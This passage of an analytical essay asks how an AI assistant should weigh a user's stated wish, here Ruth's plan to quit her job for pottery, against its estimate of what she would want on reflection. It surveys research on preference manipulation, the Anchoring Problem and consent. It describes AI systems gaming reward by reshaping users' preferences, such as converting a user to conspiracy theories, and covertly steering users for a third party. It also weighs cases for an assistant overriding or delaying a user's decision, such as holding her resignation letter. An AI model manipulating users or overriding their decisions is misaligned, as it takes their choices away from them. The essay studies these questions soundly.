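The assistant was 80 percent confident before it told her and should be about 31 percent confident afterwards. If it overrode her based on its original estimate, it would be ignoring the best evidence it has.

Ruth's answer is weaker evidence if she is too angry to take in the figures. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she would insist on resigning tonight even if she would later regret it. Her insistence then lowers the estimate only to about 69 percent. It then makes sense to suggest that she sleep on it, and a short delay that she agrees to does her little harm. A delay the assistant imposes is different, especially if something expires in the meantime. If the landlord needs an answer by Friday, holding everything until Monday makes the decision for her.

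Ruth can't learn what it is like to run a studio from information or sleep. The assistant could suggest that she rent a bench in a shared studio for a month, which would teach her something about the work, though not about depending on it for money. The case for overriding her is therefore strongest when the estimate rests on something she can't learn from information, sleep or a trial, but nobody can check such an estimate.

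### Lessons from the objections to ideal advisors

Different ways of idealizing Ruth may give different answers, which suggests that the assistant should be firm only about what every reasonable idealized version of her would agree on. It could consider a rested Ruth, a Ruth who has talked to ten potters and a Ruth looking back at seventy. They may disagree about whether she should quit her job. But if her company pays a large bonus in three weeks to anyone still employed there, all of them would tell her to wait for it. The assistant can then tell her so plainly and leave the decision about whether to quit to her.

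Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn a similar thought into a formal rule. They consider every state of mind that the person could actually come to be in, which they call θ, rather than idealized selves. They call an AI's policy π "unambiguously desirable" if, by the standards of every such state of mind, its expected value is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

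*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ

Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If an adventurous Ruth would score helping her resign at 8 and a cautious Ruth would score it at −6, the rule forbids it. If they would score arranging a year's unpaid leave at 3 and 1, the rule allows it. Carroll and colleagues also reject a permitted policy when another permitted policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for any other, so the assistant should arrange the leave instead of doing nothing.

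Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the first test, so the rule would often recommend it. The second requirement partly answers this, since doing nothing fails it whenever another permitted policy is better for somebody and worse for nobody. But Carroll and colleagues concede that in many situations no other policy passes the first test. If Ruth's company doesn't offer unpaid leave, the assistant must do nothing, and she stays in her job unless she acts without its help. That outcome favours the cautious Ruth, even though the rule was meant to favour neither.

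Agreement among the versions of Ruth can also be misleading. If the assistant simulates them all itself and has the wrong figures for what local potters earn, every version will make the same mistake, so their agreement is no more reliable than the figures.

The problem of alienation suggests that the assistant should give Ruth reasons she can recognize as her own. "You told me in March that you can't sleep when your savings fall below £10,000" is a better reason than "a wiser version of you would stay". Ruth can check the first reason against her experience and reply, for example, that she has slept badly for years because of the job.

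This advice fails when the outlook that needs correcting keeps a person from recognizing a good reason, as with Shemmer's bigot. It can also encourage manipulation. An assistant that searches for reasons Ruth will accept may find one that persuades her but has little to do with its estimate, for example that her father would have been disappointed. The assistant should therefore give her the reasons its estimate depends on, even if others would be more persuasive.

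The differences between the ideal advisor and the actual person suggest that the assistant should base its advice on what Ruth will actually do. If she hates chasing unpaid invoices and will put it off, the assistant shouldn't recommend a plan that works only if she does it every week. She might do better to sell through a shop, or to teach classes that people pay for in advance. Actualists reason the same way about Professor Procrastinate.

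The assistant's evidence may be misleading because it comes from the life Ruth wants to leave. She may be slow with paperwork because water rates bore her, and quick with it when the money is for her own pots. The assistant could also chase the invoices for her. If it assumes its help won't change, it may tell her she can't manage something they could manage together.

### The Anchoring Problem

So far Ruth's aims have stayed the same. But suppose she told the assistant in January that she wanted to become more careful with money and finish what she starts, and in June she says she no longer wants to be that sort of person. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the choice between a person's earlier and present aspirations the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds Ruth to the values she started with and may ignore a real change, while one that "chases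 the horizon" adopts whatever she now says she aspires to and may go along with a passing mood.

Lang imagines an AI advisor with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and another of the person they want to become. It gives the advice that it expects to bring the first closer to the second. When the user rejects the second model, there are three possible explanations:

- The model was wrong from the start. Perhaps Ruth only said in January that she wanted to be careful because she had just paid a large bill.
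- Her values have really changed.
- She still has the old values but is finding them hard to live up to, so she denies them. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will.

If Ruth is sincere and knows herself well, what she says will usually show whether the AI's model of her was wrong ("I never wanted that") or she has changed ("I don't want that any more"). Akrasia is harder to detect, because an akratic person may say either. Someone who finds a principle painfully demanding may decide for that reason that it was a bad principle, and this can be an honest discovery or an excuse.

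To tell them apart, Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. In an extrinsic conflict, someone wants two things but circumstances prevent them from having both, such as a hike and a concert on their only afternoon in town. Deliberation can often settle this. In an intrinsic conflict, a person has two ways of valuing the same thing and can't take up both at once. A vegetarian who longs for meat may believe that its taste is irrelevant and still be moved by it. On Callard's view, akrasia arises only in intrinsic conflicts, when someone endorses one way of valuing but acts on the other.

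Lang would have the advisor support the endorsed view by default, but not always. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him anyway. An advisor that always sided with Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in. Similarly, the pottery studio might be Ruth's latest way of avoiding something difficult, or her first step towards a life she can't yet defend well.

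### Co-reasoning and its critics

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the advisor and the user must both give reasons. The advisor contributes patterns from the user's past, and the user contributes what only they can know about their experience. The advisor expects values to persist unless something has changed, and asks for more explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly motivated. If the evidence remains unclear, it leaves its models unchanged for now.

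The advisor might ask Ruth what she was thinking when she set her goal in January, whether she has wanted to give up on other things after a bad day, and what is different this time. She only has to explain why the advisor should believe her aspirations have changed, not prove that pottery is better than accountancy.

This is a sensible way for an advisor to talk to someone, but it favours people who argue well. Ruth may have changed completely but be able to say only that she can't face another winter at the water company. Lang recognizes that people with little insight into themselves, or little capacity for long discussions, may need a different design. Much also depends on what the advisor controls. Lang says it should neither veto nor coerce, and the only thing it should refuse to do is revise its models without good reason. That refusal is harmless if the advisor only gives advice,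 but if it also has to send Ruth's letter, refusing to accept that she has changed may keep her in her job.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalized AI tries to predict something the person has to decide for themselves. Lang thinks this objection succeeds only against an advisor that dictates the answer. Co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user, and it can help them recognize a hard choice between options on a par, which no prediction could settle.

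Lang also discusses what he calls the Interference Problem. People tend to trust machines too much, even about their own values. If Ruth's advisor tells her that she values security above everything, she may believe it and start living that way, which would make the description true. Lang expects the risk to be greatest when isolated or impressionable people consult an advisor constantly, and when an advisor exploits biases or emotions.

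He replies that an advisor with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, political campaigns and relatives already influence people's values. An AI advisor at least starts from the user's own commitments and works with their consent and oversight. Users can choose how strongly it may influence them, and if they have no firm view, it can keep to factual answers. He also thinks many personalized advisors would be less dangerous than one central system.

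The comparison with advertisers is only partly reassuring. An advertiser may change what Ruth wants, but doesn't then judge whether the change was genuine. Queloz pressed the point in a published commentary. Lang, in his response *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), takes the charge to be that personalization and co-reasoning don't protect people well enough against manipulation by bad actors. Suppose the water company supplies Ruth's assistant and wants to keep its accountants. The assistant could ask good questions and give accurate reasons, but always dwell a little longer on the dangers of leaving. The conversation would look exactly like co-reasoning. Protection has to come from rules about who controls the assistant, and millions of personalized advisors don't help much if one company runs them all.

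### Producing the endorsement

An honest assistant can cause a similar problem by accident. Suppose it predicts that Ruth would reject her plan on reflection, then spends forty minutes asking about her pension, her savings and small businesses that failed. She drops the plan and thanks it. Another assistant might have asked about the pots she has sold and how she feels on Sunday nights, and she might have resigned and thanked it instead. Each assistant could cite her endorsement as proof that it understood her, even though its questions had helped produce that endorsement. Her gratitude is no better evidence than the gratitude of the altruist whom a novel turned into a contented egoist.

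Carroll and colleagues model this problem formally by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. In the standard model, an AI in state *s* takes action *a*, reaches a new state *s*′ and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Carroll and colleagues make the reward also depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and write it as *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′). They also let the AI's actions change θ, so the same action can earn a different reward after the person's state of mind changes.

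In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the AI's reward is −100 the first time. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the reward is 100 each time after that. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead after three, so it does best by converting him despite his initial objection.

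Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average satisfaction could be higher after the change than it could ever be before it, an AI that maximizes satisfaction over a long enough period will cause the change. Suppose Ruth's satisfaction would average 5 a month as she is, and 7 if the assistant taught her to want nothing more than a quiet life at the water company. If teaching her this reduces her satisfaction by 12 in total, the extra 2 a month makes up for the loss after six months.

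Considering only short periods would prevent that plan, but wouldn't prevent every harmful influence. Clickbait, for instance, pleases people at once and disappoints them later, so it looks best to an AI that considers only the next step. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose ratings an AI should maximize:

| Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to satisfy |
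| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they end up approving |
| The person at the start | It can lock in early wishes and make later life miserable |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their development allowed | The AI may have little left to do |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
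| One chosen version, such as the self in CEV | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version that could come about | Doing nothing may be the only option |

An assistant that follows the wishes Ruth had at the start has no reason to change her mind, which may make it seem the safest choice, but it could keep her in work she hates. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, if Ruth turned out to hate running a studio, the assistant would go on finding her customers and talking her out of leaving.

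Ordinary training with human feedback resembles going by the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after the model has had a chance to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they consider either encourage undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious. They remain fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

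### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides some evidence of how this works in practice. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic or their actions less true to their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. For example, a conversation would have this potential if the user asked what to do at every step and sent whatever Claude wrote.

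Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. When people handed over decisions or actions that depended on their values, the subject was most often personal relationships, followed by work and careers.

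The ratings matter most for Ruth's case. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it gave low ratings, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, gave higher ratings than average, and most of them still held the belief.

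A person's later approval or regret can therefore reveal that they acted out of character, but it won't reveal a mistake if the conversation also changed the beliefs they would use to judge it. If Ruth's assistant convinced her of the false claim that most pottery studios fail within a year, she might be grateful for the rest of her life because she would still believe it.

The study is limited because few users rate their conversations, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The classifiers also analyzed only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who later regretted a decision and didn't come back to say so.

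Developers can't assume that training will correct disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked replies using a preference model, a model that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking replies this way didn't change the share of disempowering ones much.

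### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, and that designers should set limits on how they do it. A system can influence people without giving them an argument. In an experiment they cite, on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions those people expressed.

One of their proposed limits is that the person should endorse how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. By itself this would allow an assistant to turn Ruth into someone who approves. They therefore add a limit on how far the AI may move a person's preferences away from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance between the two at time *t*, the limits are:

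*d*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *B*, and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> at every step

Suppose we score Ruth's wish to leave from 0 to 10. Over four weeks, her scores would be 8, 8, 7 and 7 without the assistant, and are 8, 6, 5 and 3 with it. The weekly distances between the two are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. If *B* is 6 and δ<sub>max</sub> is 3, the assistant has broken both limits, because the total of 8 exceeds *B* and the fourth week's distance of 4 exceeds δ<sub>max</sub>.

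But the truth can also change people's minds quickly. If Ruth doesn't know that the landlord is about to double the rent, telling her might cut her wish to leave from 8 to 2 in a minute. With these numbers, the limit would forbid telling her. Kanwal and Tran also require that an AI not worsen people's factual errors, and say it may help correct them, but this doesn't exempt corrections from the limit on influence. A better baseline would solve much of the problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI in education with a human tutor. In Ruth's case, we could compare the assistant with a well-informed friend, who would mention the rent.

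They also propose that an AI unsure what someone wants should protect that person's ability to shape their own future. This favours unpaid leave, part-time work or a short lease over anything hard to reverse. It is good advice for Ruth as long as such options exist and keeping her options open doesn't end up preventing her from ever leaving.

### Who has the last word?

Even an accurate and uncontaminated estimate of what Ruth would want might not entitle anyone to override her wishes. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when it matters that someone would have consented. If you are about to step onto an unsafe bridge and we have no common language, perhaps I am allowed to hold you back because you would agree if you understood. But hypothetical consent may no more justify an action than hypothetical water quenches thirst. And if you would agree because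 the bridge is dangerous, the danger alone seems to justify holding you back.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. Both would refuse it if they were awake, one because of a fear of needles he would like to be rid of, and the other because of deeply held religious beliefs. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the religious one is at least more troubling, because it attacks something central to who she is. Even if the doctors don't share her beliefs, they have a reason to hold back because the beliefs are deeply hers, so what she would have said can matter in its own right.

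Enoch concludes that autonomy involves two concerns. One is *nonalienation*, living according to one's own deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can sometimes serve it. The other is *sovereignty*, having the final say. When Enoch asks for the salt at dinner, his daughter sometimes refuses to pass it because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy. It doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions, because he has already made a decision.

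Ruth's job matters much more than salt, but the decision is just as clearly hers. The assistant's estimate may show that resigning conflicts with her deepest commitments, which is a good reason to speak up, but it can't show that she has consented to staying. Enoch even thinks doctors should give a transfusion to a religious patient who is afraid of dying and asks for one against his own deep convictions, though Enoch allows that other considerations may explain why they should. The bridge case doesn't justify overriding Ruth either, because she and the assistant share a language and it can explain the danger in a minute.

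The estimate has more authority when the assistant can't ask Ruth. Suppose she schedules her resignation letter for nine o'clock on Monday and boards a plane. At eight, the company offers a year's salary to anyone who volunteers to leave, but not to those who have already resigned. The assistant should surely hold the letter until she lands. She didn't know about the offer when she scheduled the letter, and she can still send it that afternoon, only a few hours late.

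Even here, the assistant needs to predict both whether she would say yes and whether she would mind not being asked. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Some people would feel the same about an assistant that rearranged their affairs while they were on a plane.

Having the final say doesn't guarantee that a choice reflects what someone really cares about. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, applies the same distinction to adaptive preferences, starting from the thought that consent is extremely important and often suspicious. If Ruth had stayed at the water company for twenty years because she had learned to expect nothing better, the decision to stay would still be hers. An assistant could reasonably ask her about it, but couldn't hand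 in her notice for her.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they recognize that this could lead to paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. They answer that users should decide what the AI helps them pursue. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes an AI to help them act in line with their higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term aims.

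Ruth could therefore have told her assistant in January to make her wait two days if she tried to resign after a bad review. The assistant would then be delaying her letter at her own request. But she may tell it on Thursday to forget the rule. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks an AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore this and order a burger. Alice gave both instructions, so requiring her consent doesn't settle which one to follow. For Ruth, a two-day wait seems reasonable because she made the rule for exactly this situation and can resign when the two days are up. A rule that bound her for years would be much harder to defend.

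Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI should not be aligned with anyone's preferences, present or idealized. They argue that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, and that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in these standards help negotiate them.

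People already rely on such standards. They expect a careers adviser to ask whether someone is sure about resigning, but don't expect this of a secretary who types the letter. A reasonable standard for a general-purpose assistant might be to tell Ruth the important facts once, offer to wait until morning, and send the letter if she still wants it to. OpenAI's instruction to push back politely and then respect the user's decision is similar. A service that people hire to protect them from impulsive decisions could follow a stricter standard.

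Standards of this kind don't settle the disagreement about paternalism, because the people negotiating them would still have to decide how firm an assistant should be. Some users would want more resistance than the standard provides, and others would resent any. The assistant would also still need to estimate what Ruth wants, so it can tell which facts matter to her. But she could find out before relying on it whether it would send her letter. She couldn't do that if the decision depended on its private estimate of what she would want on reflection.
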